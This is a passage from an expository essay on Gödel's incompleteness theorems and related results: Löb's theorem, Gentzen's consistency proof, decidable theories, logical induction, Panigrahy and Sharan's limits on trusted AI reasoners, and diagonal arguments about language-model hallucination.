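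Mathematicians have rarely encountered this limit. Feferman said in 2006 that nobody had shown any famous unsolved problem about whole numbers to be unprovable in PA. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, some people speculated that it was unprovable in PA. Wiles used methods far beyond arithmetic, but a purely arithmetical proof may still exist. Centuries of failure to prove something are therefore poor evidence that it is unprovable. In a companion article, *The impact of the incompleteness theorems on mathematics*, Feferman calls the theorems' actual importance for mathematics "little understood".

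Feferman also rejects an argument by the physicist Freeman Dyson that physics must be inexhaustible because its laws include arithmetic. The sentences that Gödel's theorem leaves unsettled are about whole numbers, so the specifically physical laws might still be complete. Franzén makes the same point. The philosopher Richard Zach, reviewing Franzén's book, agrees that Dyson drew his conclusion too quickly, but thinks Franzén dismisses such arguments too briefly, since much depends on what counts as a physical statement.

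### Proving one's own consistency

Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of Cons(PA) inside PA, but such a proof would not reassure anyone who doubted PA's consistency, because an inconsistent PA would prove Cons(PA) too. Chow writes that doubts about such a system "would hardly be allayed just because it vouched for itself".

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) claims that PA can prove its own consistency if one understands consistency differently. Cons(PA) is a single sentence about all numbers. Artemov replaces it with an infinite series of sentences, one for each numeral n, each stating that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. PA proves each of these sentences. It also proves that a certain program, given any n, writes out a PA proof of the nth sentence. If n codes a proof, the program measures how complex the formulas in it are, defines truth for formulas up to that complexity,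 and shows that every line is true while "0 = 1" is not. PA can define truth for each level of complexity but not for all levels at once, so these arguments do not combine into a proof of Cons(PA). In *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Grobner (2026) extends the method to set theory, but in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) notes that PA cannot prove the consistency of PA + Cons(PA) in this way.

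None of this conflicts with Gödel's theorem, but it probably would not reassure anyone. Artemov describes a trick program that comes with the same guarantee. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the check as a proof that n does not. If so, it derives that same sentence from the contradiction. PA proves that this program always succeeds, but the program would also succeed for an inconsistent system. Artemov excludes it by requiring the program to come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency. Any reassurance then comes from that argument, which uses induction for formulas of every complexity, and someone who doubts PA probably doubts that induction.

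### Using arithmetic to doubt arithmetic

Gödel's theorems are results of ordinary and quite elementary mathematics, since Peano arithmetic can reproduce the argument for the first. Anyone who accepts the theorems therefore accepts a good deal of reasoning about whole numbers, and cannot use them to argue that no mathematical proof is trustworthy.

A sceptic could answer, as Hume did, that people may use reason against itself. This works only if trusting arithmetic leads to a conclusion that undermines that trust, and incompleteness does not undermine it. A more moderate sceptic could coherently trust the weak arithmetic used in Gödel's proof and doubt ZFC, but would need a reason to doubt it other than incompleteness, such as the contradictions in early set theory.

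Computers have also checked proofs of the incompleteness theorem. *James R Meyer vs Kurt Gödel* (2009), a blog post about a man who claimed to have found a mistake in Gödel's proof, points out that such a check leaves essentially two ways to go wrong. The software might accept an invalid proof, or somebody might have stated the theorem incorrectly. Fallibilists can fairly say that these possibilities never quite disappear, but both are ordinary errors that would still be possible if arithmetic were complete.

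### Complete and decidable theories

In 1929 the Polish logician Mojżesz Presburger proved that the arithmetic of addition alone, now called Presburger arithmetic, is complete and that a program can decide every question in it. Its sentences can include "for all numbers" and "for some number", but not multiplication of one variable by another.

Suppose a post office sells only 3-cent and 5-cent stamps, and someone asks whether these can make up every amount from 8 cents upwards. In symbols, with 3y short for y + y + y and 5z for a similar sum, the question is whether

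∀x (x ≥ 8 → ∃y ∃z (x = 3y + 5z)).

Trying one amount after another would never finish, because there are infinitely many. The decision method instead removes the quantifiers, starting from the inside.

1. For a given x and y, there is a suitable z exactly when 3y is at most x and x − 3y is divisible by 5.
2. Only the values 0 to 4 matter for y, because three 5-cent stamps can replace any five 3-cent stamps. These values give totals of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 cents in 3-cent stamps. So x is possible exactly when it exceeds one of these five totals by a multiple of 5 (which may be zero).
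3. The amounts 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 all pass this test. Every larger amount exceeds one of them by a multiple of 5, so it passes too. The answer is yes.

If the question had started at 7 cents, the answer would have been no. Of the five totals, only 12 differs from 7 by a multiple of 5, and it is too large.

The Polish-American logician Alfred Tarski proved a similar result for the algebra of the real numbers, which logicians call the theory of real closed fields. For example, x² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution exactly when b² ≥ 4c, so a question about infinitely many possible values of x becomes a calculation with b and c. Tarski found a way to do this for every sentence of the theory. His method also decides questions in elementary geometry, which can be translated into algebra using coordinates.

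Gödel's theorem does not apply to this theory, even though it includes multiplication, because its language cannot pick out the whole numbers among the reals and so cannot describe the successive steps of a program. Adding the sine function would change this, because the zeros of sine are evenly spaced and can serve as whole numbers.

A correct program for either theory correctly answers every one of the infinitely many questions that can be put to it, but it may be very slow. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any program that decides Presburger arithmetic needs an astronomical number of steps for some fairly short sentences.

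### Finite lists of questions

For any finite list of questions, some lookup table contains all the right answers, so no undecidability theorem rules out a machine that is right about them all. Feferman mentioned three unsolved conjectures in his lecture: that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes, and the Riemann hypothesis. A programmer in his audience could have written eight programs, one for each possible set of answers. If each conjecture is either true or false, one of the programs would have been infallible about all three, but she could not have told which.

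The same is true of the halting problem for a thousand particular programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables of answers, but a reasoner could find the right one knowing only how many of the programs halt. If the number were 613, she could run all thousand in parallel until 613 had stopped, and conclude that the other 387 run forever. No theorem rules out a machine that has this number stored in its memory, though no general method can supply it for every list of programs.

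People sometimes manage to fill in such a table. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof that a Turing machine with five states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, will never halt if it has not halted after 47,176,870 steps. There are about 17 trillion such machines.

Incompleteness does apply to larger machines, however. Logicians have designed a machine with fewer than 750 states that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and halts only if it finds one. The table for machines of this size is finite, but if ZFC is consistent, it contains a correct answer that ZFC cannot prove. A machine could give every answer in the table infallibly without anyone having grounds to be certain of every entry.

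### Hilbert's programme

Gödel's second theorem did defeat a hope of the German mathematician David Hilbert. Troubled by the contradictions in set theory, Hilbert wanted to express mathematics in formal systems and prove them consistent by "finitary" reasoning. He never defined the term exactly, but finitary reasoning was to deal only with finite objects, such as strings of symbols, and never treat an infinite collection as complete.

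A proof of this kind would have been valuable. Suppose a consistent system with basic arithmetic proves that every number has some property that a calculation can check. Then the statement is true, because if some number were a counterexample, the system could also prove that by calculation and would be inconsistent. People who doubted that infinite sets exist could therefore have trusted proofs of such statements that used them. The guarantee does not cover every kind of statement. Franzén points out that ZFC could be consistent and yet prove, falsely, that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes.

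The earlier objection to self-vouching does not apply to Hilbert's plan, because he wanted to secure a system by weaker means than those in doubt. But if PA includes all finitary reasoning, a finitary proof of PA's consistency would also be a proof in PA, which the second theorem rules out. In 1931 Gödel thought there might be finitary proofs that PA cannot express. The mathematician John von Neumann disagreed, and within a few years Gödel came to agree with him. Hilbert never did, and wrote in 1934 that Gödel's result showed only that one must use the finitary standpoint "in a sharper way". According to Feferman, almost everybody now accepts that the original programme cannot be carried out even for arithmetic.

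### Gentzen's consistency proof

In 1936 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent by using a principle that PA cannot prove. Chow explains the idea as a game with sentences of arithmetic on a board. The player wins if she reaches a true sentence without variables, such as 2 + 2 = 4. On each turn she points to a sentence. If it has the form "A or B", she adds either part to the board, and if it says that some number has a property, she adds an instance for a number of her choice. If it has the form "A and B", or says that every number has a property, an opponent chooses which part or instance replaces it.

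Intuitively, she can force a win exactly when at least one sentence on the board is true. People who find the idea of truth about infinitely many numbers obscure can therefore talk about winning strategies instead. Gentzen showed how to construct a winning strategy for every sentence that PA proves. There is no winning strategy for "0 = 1", so PA does not prove it.

Gentzen also had to show that the games always end, and for this he used ordinals, which Chow writes as nested lists. The smallest is the empty list, [ ]. Next come [ [ ] ], then [ [ ], [ ] ], and so on, and [ [ [ ] ] ] is larger than all of these. A countdown from [ [ [ ] ] ] must first drop to a list of empty lists. That list may have a million members, but after that the countdown can take at most a million more steps. Nobody can say in advance how long the countdown will take, but it has to end. Gentzen's proof assumes that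 countdowns also end for lists nested to any depth, at least when a program generates the countdown. Chow reports that everything else in the proof fits within primitive recursive arithmetic, which does not refer to infinite sets.

Primitive recursive arithmetic with this assumption proves that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do, but it lacks PA's induction for arbitrarily complicated formulas, so it is neither weaker nor stronger than PA. Someone who distrusts such induction but accepts that countdowns end has a good reason to trust PA, but the proof doesn't help someone who distrusts both.

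Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, was in the second group. He said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected PA might turn out to be inconsistent, and objected that Gentzen had only claimed his principle was self-evident. About a year later, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew it.

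Chow replies to Voevodsky that Gentzen gave an argument for the principle, and that the argument is not unusual by normal mathematical standards. Rejecting all mathematics of this kind, on the grounds that no program can in general compute where a countdown ends, would also mean giving up standard results such as the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which many students learn in their first analysis course. Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians, took a middle position in a passage that *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021) reproduces. They found Gentzen's reasoning less convincing than the kind Hilbert had wanted, and called its certainty "essentially a matter of personal psychology for each mathematician".

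Every consistency proof relies on some assumption that a sceptic can question. As Chow says, this is obvious even without Gödel's theorem, since it is the regress of reasons. Gödel and Turing proved limits on how many questions a system can settle and on whether it can prove its own consistency. Someone who doubts Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes can question an assumption, a step, or her own reading of the proof. She could still question all of these if PA were complete and proved its own consistency.

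## Whether a reasoner can vouch for its own reliability

A consistent system can still prove falsehoods, so someone who relies on its proofs also wants to know that what it proves is true. The four views disagree about whether a reasoner can know this about itself. Lucas's and Penrose's arguments require people to know that their own reasoning is sound, while fallibilists deny that anyone can be certain of this. For formal systems, a theorem of the logician Martin Löb answers the question.

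### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked about the reverse of Gödel's sentence G. Suppose a system F proves that a certain sentence is equivalent to its own provability in F. Does F prove the sentence? Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, answered yes, and derived the answer from a more general theorem. Write Prov(S) for the arithmetical sentence which expresses that F proves S. For any F with enough arithmetic:

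If F proves Prov(S) → S, then F proves S.

The proof resembles a verbal paradox that Löb added to his paper at the referee's suggestion. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the bottle holds thirty tablets." Suppose it is true. Then the bottle holds thirty tablets if the sentence is true, and we have supposed that it is, so the bottle holds thirty tablets. We have shown that if the sentence is true, the bottle holds thirty tablets. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and the bottle holds thirty tablets. The same argument would prove any claim. The corresponding sentence in Löb's proof has "provable" in place of "true". F can express provability, so the reasoning yields a theorem instead of a paradox.

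The proof uses three facts about provability.

- (a) If F proves A, then F also proves Prov(A), because it can check the proof.
- (b) F proves that if A → B and A are both provable, then B is provable.
- (c) F proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)), which is fact (a) stated within F.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the argument in roughly this form.

1. Suppose F proves Prov(S) → S. A diagonal construction gives a sentence L for which F proves L ↔ (Prov(L) → S).
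2. F can now reason about L. If L is provable, so is Prov(L) → S, because of the equivalence. Prov(L) is also provable, by (c). Then S is provable, by (b). So F proves Prov(L) → Prov(S).
3. Together with the supposition in step 1, this means that F proves Prov(L) → S.
4. That is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so F proves L.
5. By (a), F proves Prov(L), and by step 3 it proves S.

If S is "0 = 1", then Prov(S) → S amounts to Cons(F). A consistent F does not prove 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it does not prove Cons(F), which is Gödel's second theorem. Löb's theorem extends this to every sentence that F does not prove. For example, if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it does not prove "if PA proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", even though it refutes 2 + 2 = 5. When F does prove S, the implication Prov(S) → S follows trivially from S and adds no support to it. A consistent system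 therefore cannot prove, for every S, that if it proves S, then S is true. If the system is sound, all these implications are true, but it proves only those for which it already proves S.

The website Arbital's *Löb's theorem* calls this "a problem of self-trust". A reasoner can still say that whatever she knows is true, since nobody can know a falsehood. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, logics of knowledge usually take that principle as an axiom, but the corresponding principle fails for provability. Belief is more like provability, because people can believe falsehoods. A hypothetical pharmacist might draw every consequence of her beliefs, always notice what she believes, and be able to form sentences like L. Before counting, she is convinced that if she believes a bottle holds thirty tablets, it does. By Löb's argument, she will then believe that it holds thirty without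 counting. The logician Raymond Smullyan called a reasoner "modest" if the only beliefs she trusts are ones she already holds. Ordinary people can more easily avoid forming such unsupported beliefs, because they don't draw every consequence of what they believe.

### Adding trust as an axiom

A system that cannot prove its own soundness could perhaps be extended with axioms that assert it. Let F⁺ be F together with the axiom Prov(S) → S for every sentence S, where Prov still means provability in F. If F is sound, the new axioms are true, so F⁺ is sound too. It proves Cons(F) and therefore Gödel's G. But the new axioms cover only what F proves, and F⁺ proves more than F does. Löb's theorem also applies to F⁺, so F⁺ cannot prove its own soundness either.

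A consistent system can have axioms stating that an earlier system is truthful, but it cannot have such axioms about itself for every sentence. Let V be F together with the axioms "if V proves S, then S", for every S. Standard techniques for self-reference make it possible to write V down. V then satisfies the condition of Löb's theorem for every sentence, so it proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

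Trusting an earlier system can also introduce a contradiction. The first section described F plus not-Cons(F), a consistent system with a false axiom. This system proves that F proves 0 = 1, and therefore that the system itself proves 0 = 1. If someone adds the axiom that the system proves only truths, 0 = 1 follows, so the extended system is inconsistent.

Turing studied how far such additions can go in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). The sequence starts with a sound system F₀. F₁ is F₀ with the added axiom Cons(F₀), F₂ is F₁ with the added axiom Cons(F₁), and so on. All these systems combined form another formal system, whose consistency can be added as a further axiom. Turing labelled the stages with ordinals, which continue counting beyond the finite numbers. Each stage is stronger than those before it but still cannot prove its own consistency.

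Turing nevertheless found that for every program P that never halts, some system soon after the first infinite stage proves that P never halts. This result depends on a trick in how the list of systems is described, so it does not get around his own theorem. The nth system on the list is Fₙ if P has not halted within n steps, and U′ if it has, where U is the combination of everything on the list and U′ is U with the axiom Cons(U). If P ever halted, U would contain U′, so U would prove its own consistency and be inconsistent. F₀ can prove that if P halts, U is inconsistent. Since U′ also has the axiom that U is consistent, it proves that P never halts.

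If P never halts, the list contains only F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, and U′ is sound. But anyone relying on U′ must first know that the list never switches to U′, which means knowing that P never halts. Feferman showed in 1962 that with a stronger form of trust axiom, every truth of arithmetic appears at some stage of such a progression. His result has the same limitation, since no program can determine in general which descriptions of stages are genuine.

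### A system that other people trust

People might have reasons to trust a system that cannot vouch for itself. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that this trust gives those people an advantage over the system. They define three properties for AI systems that, given a problem, either answer it or abstain.

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. If it makes random choices, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be correct.
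- A group of people *trust* a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may come from a proof, from tests or from both.
- A system is a *human-level reasoning system* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Accuracy and trust are separate properties, because people may trust an inaccurate system after too few tests or fail to recognise an accurate one. Panigrahy and Sharan's main theorem is that no system can have all three properties.

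The problem is to determine whether a program halts on every input. In the simplest case, the system A always responds and makes no random choices. Let Q be a program that ignores its input and runs A on Q's own text. If A answers that Q always halts, Q enters an endless loop. Otherwise, Q stops.

Suppose A is accurate. It cannot answer that Q always halts, because Q would then loop and the answer would be false. So Q halts on every input. A cannot answer that Q sometimes fails to halt either, because that answer would also be false, so A abstains. Anyone who assumes A is accurate can use this argument to conclude that Q always halts.

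Panigrahy and Sharan also cover systems that make random choices or may never respond. In this version of the proof, Q takes a program P and a record r that is supposed to list every step of a run of A on P. Q checks whether r is genuine and ends with the answer "P always halts". If so, Q runs P on the pair (P, r) and returns the result with "Not" in front. If not, Q stops at once.

The first lemma is that if A is accurate, Q always halts. Q can check any finite record in finite time, and it runs P only if A has answered that P always halts. If A is accurate, that answer is true, so running P also halts.

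According to the second lemma, A never answers that Q always halts. Suppose it did, on a run with record r. Given the pair (Q, r), Q would run itself on the same pair and return the negation of its own result, which is impossible. Panigrahy and Sharan state this lemma without conditions, but it also requires A to be accurate. If A wrongly answered that Q always halts, Q could call itself forever and never return a result, so there would be no contradiction.

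They describe their proof as a restatement of Gödel's, but they add a distinction between being accurate and being trusted, which makes explicit what people outside the system have to assume. The theorem also extends to other questions about programs, such as whether a program ever enters a state that its designers have labelled harmful, provided that A always responds and never enters such a state itself. The same technique applies to planning. If each step of a program's run counts as a move and halting is the goal, there is a planning problem on which A abstains, even though people who trust A have a short proof that no sequence of moves reaches the goal.

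### Time limits and probabilities

Turing's theorem requires infinitely many questions, but a version of Panigrahy and Sharan's result holds for finite problems. Let T be a time limit, say a trillion steps, and let Q be a program that runs A on the question of whether Q halts within T steps. Q stops if A answers no, and loops forever if A gives any other response.

Q can halt only after A has answered no. If A is accurate, that answer is true, so Q does not halt within T steps. This proof is just as short when T is a trillion trillion. Yet an accurate A must abstain if it has only T − c steps, where c is the small, fixed number of steps Q needs apart from running A. If A answered no in that time, Q would halt within T steps and the answer would be false.

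A slower system can answer correctly by running Q for T steps, observing that it has not stopped, and answering no. Q would then stop, but only after the limit. The finite version therefore limits how quickly a system can answer correctly, and people can use trust as a shortcut that A cannot safely use.

Panigrahy and Sharan restate the result as a search for a route through a network of T places, where a program lists the roads out of each place. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that no route exists, but A needs almost T steps to determine this.

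They also relax the requirement that the system, A, never err. In their version of calibration, if A answers "halts" with probability p greater than 0, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". They prove that for any calibrated A that always responds, some program R halts with probability at least 0.99, but A never answers "halts" for it.

R runs A many times on R's own text and compares how often A answers "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads. R loops forever if "halts" seems more frequent than heads, and halts if it seems less frequent. When the two probabilities differ, the comparison is wrong at most 1% of the time.

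| Probability that A answers "halts" | Probability that R halts | Is A calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | No |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1 | No |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | At least 0.99 | No |
| 0 | At least 0.99 | It can be |

When the probability is exactly 0.5, the comparison usually goes on forever, so R rarely halts. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must abstain every time. Their definition does not quite imply this, because a tolerance of 0.25 also lets A answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time, but a calibrated A still never gives the right answer.

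The definition is also stricter than calibration in the usual sense. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance. Panigrahy and Sharan require a system to be close to the true probability for every program. A system could get R badly wrong and still be calibrated in the forecaster's sense, because R is only one of many programs.

### Giving the system the same premise

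The people who solve Q assume that A is accurate, a premise A does not have. Without it, they can prove only that if A is accurate, Q always halts. A can prove this conditional too, if it can reproduce a few lines of reasoning about programs. Lucas's argument had the same gap, but Panigrahy and Sharan state the premise openly and do not claim that people surpass every machine.

The premise also makes the human solution less secure than the word "provably" suggests. If a person trusts A because it has passed a million tests, those tests are her only grounds for thinking that Q always halts. If A is inaccurate, it might answer that Q always halts, which would make Q loop, and her valid proof would have a false conclusion. In the simplest case she can avoid relying on the premise by running Q, which stops soon after A abstains. In the version with records, Q has infinitely many possible inputs,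 so she can't run it on all of them.

If engineers now supply the premise by building a new system A′ that assumes the old A was accurate, A′ can answer the question about the old Q. But A′ has its own Q, as Panigrahy and Sharan point out. This is Turing's sequence of systems again. If the engineers instead give A the premise that A is accurate even with this premise included, A can follow the human proof and answer that Q always halts. Q then loops, which makes the premise false. The system V, which asserted its own truthfulness, failed for a similar reason.

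Anyone other than A therefore has the advantage. A second machine could be given the premise that A is accurate and solve Q as easily as a person can. A person can also be in A's position. For example, Hannah could have three buttons, marked "the lamp will light", "it won't light" and "I don't know", and a lamp that lights after one minute unless she has pressed the first. If she never gives a false answer, she presses "I don't know", and the lamp lights. Everybody who trusts her can predict this. She can predict it too, but pressing the button for that answer would make it false. Like McCullough's thought experiment with brain probes, this example does not depend on whether the mind is a machine. By analogy with Panigrahy and Sharan's definitions, an accurate person whom others trust also fails to be a human-level reasoner.

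A committee has the same limit. If the buttons record its majority vote, each member who trusts the committee can see that the lamp will light, but the committee cannot vote for that answer without being wrong. Members can correct one another's mistakes, and a committee may make far fewer errors than any of its members, but it cannot correctly answer questions whose answers depend in this way on its own vote.

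Two formal systems, M and N, cannot completely vouch for each other without contradiction. Suppose that, for every statement S, M has the axiom "if N proves S, then S" and N has the axiom "if M proves S, then S." If M proves S, then N can verify this and use its axiom to prove S. M can prove that N would do this, so M's own axiom lets it prove "if M proves S, then S." By Löb's theorem, M then proves S, and since S was arbitrary, M is inconsistent. A later system can have this kind of trust in an earlier one, but the trust cannot be circular. An outside checker cannot always supply the missing verdict either, since Bastounis and colleagues proved that checkers that always respond also fail.

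### Believing each claim but not all of them

A reasoner can make a weaker claim about itself, for example that it is right 99.9% of the time. Suppose a historian writes a book containing 1,000 claims, each of which has a probability of 0.999 of being true, and that the errors are independent of each other. The probability that none of the claims is false is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A writer can have excellent grounds for each claim in her book, and yet the book probably contains at least one mistake. If it made 6,905 independent claims and she was 99.9% confident in each, she could be just as confident that at least one was wrong.

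The philosopher David Makinson introduced the paradox of the preface in 1965. An author who admits in her preface that her book contains errors contradicts the book's claims taken together, so her beliefs cannot all be true. An inconsistent formal system would prove every sentence, but the author avoids this because she does not infer from her belief in each claim that all of them are true. If two independent claims each have a probability of 0.999, the probability that both are true is about 0.998, and the joint probability keeps falling as she adds more claims. She may reasonably believe each claim and also believe that some of them are wrong.

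The 37% figure holds only if errors in the claims are independent. If all 1,000 claims came from one archive that was entirely reliable with probability 0.999 and entirely wrong otherwise, the chance that none was false would be 99.9%. A lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner is the opposite extreme. Each claim that "this ticket will lose" has a probability of 0.999, but one of these claims is certain to be false. A reasoner who knows her error rate therefore still needs to know whether her errors tend to occur together.

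Löb's proof does not carry over directly to this kind of trust. Step 2 uses fact (b), that a reasoner who accepts A → B and A also accepts B. If "accepts" means "considers at least 99.9% likely", a reasoner can accept both premises without accepting B, because they guarantee only that B is at least 99.8% likely. The historian can therefore think that nearly everything she is 99.9% sure of is true, without having to believe everything by Löb's argument.

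She needs evidence for the figure, and other people can help provide it. Suppose a checker examines 3,000 of her claims, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. If her error rate were 0.1% or more, the checker would find no mistakes in such a sample less than 5% of the time. But the sample only supports conclusions about claims of the same kind. A million correct answers to ordinary questions would be weak evidence of how a system responds to Q, which is designed to exploit that system. In Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, trust means that a system never errs on any of infinitely many questions, and no finite number of tests could show that.

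### Probabilities for mathematical statements

The historian's method assumes that she already has sensible probabilities. It is not obvious what these should be for mathematics, because the standard axioms of probability assign probability 1 to all logical truths, even those nobody has proved. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute addressed this problem with a program that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities as it finds more proofs. Some of these sentences are about the program's own probabilities.

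"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities a program assigns to mathematical sentences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 80 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.8. The program counts as a logical inductor if, very roughly, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits. Suppose the program kept pricing claims of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents when only a tenth of them were true. A trader could then earn more and more by selling shares in them. A logical inductor's prices must therefore move towards 10 cents for digits it has not yet had time to compute, unless fast traders can find some pattern in the digits.

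Traders in a logical inductor's market can bet on the sentence "Today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents." If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying it; if the price were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would profit by selling. The price therefore gets so close to 50 cents that traders cannot reliably profit from whether it is above or below. This kind of trading gives logical inductors accurate beliefs about their own current beliefs, but not to arbitrary precision.

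The same loss of precision lets logical inductors trust their future beliefs. Someone who expects to think longer and learn more should normally defer to her later self. If she learned that she would consider a claim 80% likely next year, she should consider it about 80% likely now. But she cannot do this for every claim. Let S be the claim "Next year I will consider S less than 50% likely." If she learned that her probability for S next year would be 49%, she would know that S was true and should be certain of it now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a companion paper, avoids this problem by giving a logical inductor only limited-precision access to its future probabilities. With this restriction, the inductor eventually gives a claim a probability of about 80% or more in cases where its later probability will be clearly above 80%.

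A logical inductor that works from the axioms of PA also comes to assign high probability to PA's consistency, in a limited sense. If PA is consistent, then for any computable limit on proof length, even one that grows extremely fast from day to day, the inductor's probability that PA has no contradiction within that day's limit approaches 1. Its probability for Cons(PA), which covers proofs of every length, stays below 1 however long it runs, because PA does not prove Cons(PA).

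The known algorithm is far too slow to be practical. Each day it simulates a growing number of traders, tests their bets against the combinations of truth values that it has not yet ruled out, and searches by brute force for suitable prices. A hundred sentences have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰. The guarantees also apply only in the limit. Any finite run of bad prices allows traders only a limited profit, so a program could misprice everything for a trillion days and still be a logical inductor. Nobody can tell from the theorem whether the prices on a particular day are already any good.

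## Whether the theorems explain the errors AI systems make

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state plausible falsehoods as fact. Researchers call this hallucination. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all of them wrong (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

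Several researchers have used diagonal arguments like Turing's to prove that every language model must hallucinate. Such a proof can be valid without explaining mistakes like this one.

### Correct answers that differ from every model's

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give the best-known proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a language model as a program that turns any string of text into another, and the truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if, however long it is trained, its output differs from f's on at least one input. By this definition, even "I don't know" is a hallucination unless it is f's output for that input.

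The proof starts with a list of models, and a program can generate this list. It could include every program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length. Xu and colleagues say this covers all existing language models. Each stage of a model's training has its own place on the list. The proof also lists all possible questions and makes the correct answer to question n differ from model n's answer. In this table of invented answers, each correct answer is one more than the number in bold.

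| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 1 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 2 | **9** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Every model on the list is now wrong somewhere. If the correct answer to question n is instead made to differ from the answers of all the models from 0 to n, each model is wrong infinitely often. Model 5, for example, is wrong about question 5 and every question after it. More training does not help, because the further-trained versions are on the list too. Combining several models does not help either, because the combination is another program of the same kind.

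The function f is computable, so some program answers all these questions correctly, though it is not on the list. Xu and colleagues also prove that for any single model, whatever its running time, there is a computable f that it fails to match. But f may be different for each model, and its answers count as correct only by definition. Even a program that adds whole numbers perfectly would hallucinate in this sense if f gave 2 + 2 as 5. The theorem shows that no model fits every conceivable set of correct answers, but not that a given model must fail to match the actual answers to people's questions.

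Xu and colleagues connect the theorem to real questions by listing problems that are too hard for existing models. One is to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are over a million such strings for n = 20, and the number doubles with each extra letter, so a model whose running time grows more slowly must fail for large enough n. Another is to decide sentences of Presburger arithmetic, some of which take an enormous number of steps. These limits are real, but failing to list a million strings has little in common with inventing someone's birthday. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not cover errors on problems within a model's computational reach, that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem does not apply to a model that can consult a database or search engine.

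### Other arguments for inevitability

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, repeat the diagonal argument and add questions that have a fixed meaning, such as whether a given program halts. A model that must answer yes or no to all of these is wrong infinitely often, by the forced-answer theorem. Mohsin and colleagues point out that users do ask such questions, for example whether a loop in their code will end. But many loops are easy to analyse, and a model can decline to answer about the others. (Their printed proof that every listed model errs infinitely often contains a slip, because its formula picks out each model only once. The version by Xu and colleagues does not have this problem.)

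Mohsin and colleagues also give a counting argument that does not depend on undecidability. A thousand unrelated yes-or-no facts have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, but there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than a thousand bits. So for some sets of answers, no program that short gets every answer right. Nothing of fixed size, whether a model or a notebook, can store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts.

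*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) examines how a model combines the knowledge in its parts. Ideally, an answer would report this knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the parts supply, draw on every relevant part, and be the best answer the knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the parts' knowledge achieves all four when the parts compete to assert a fact they share.

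Karpowicz gives the example of a model with information that two countries were negotiating and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but no information about the outcome. If the model answers that they agreed to cut tariffs by 15%, it invents a detail. If it answers only that it has no information about the outcome, it leaves out what it could have reported. It could also answer that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that the outcome is unknown. Karpowicz objects that this may irritate users, who tend to prefer a complete story. That objection is about users' preferences, and many users would find this third answer exactly right.

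The theorem is more persuasive about confidence. A language model adds up scores from its parts and then converts the total into probabilities. If two parts each favour "yes" at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, adding their scores multiplies the odds, giving 16 to 1, or about 94%. That figure is reasonable if the parts have independent evidence, but too high if both rely on the same evidence. Karpowicz stresses that an overconfident answer may still be true, and that he has not proved that every model or every query must fail.

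### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but only about one user in a million encounters one.

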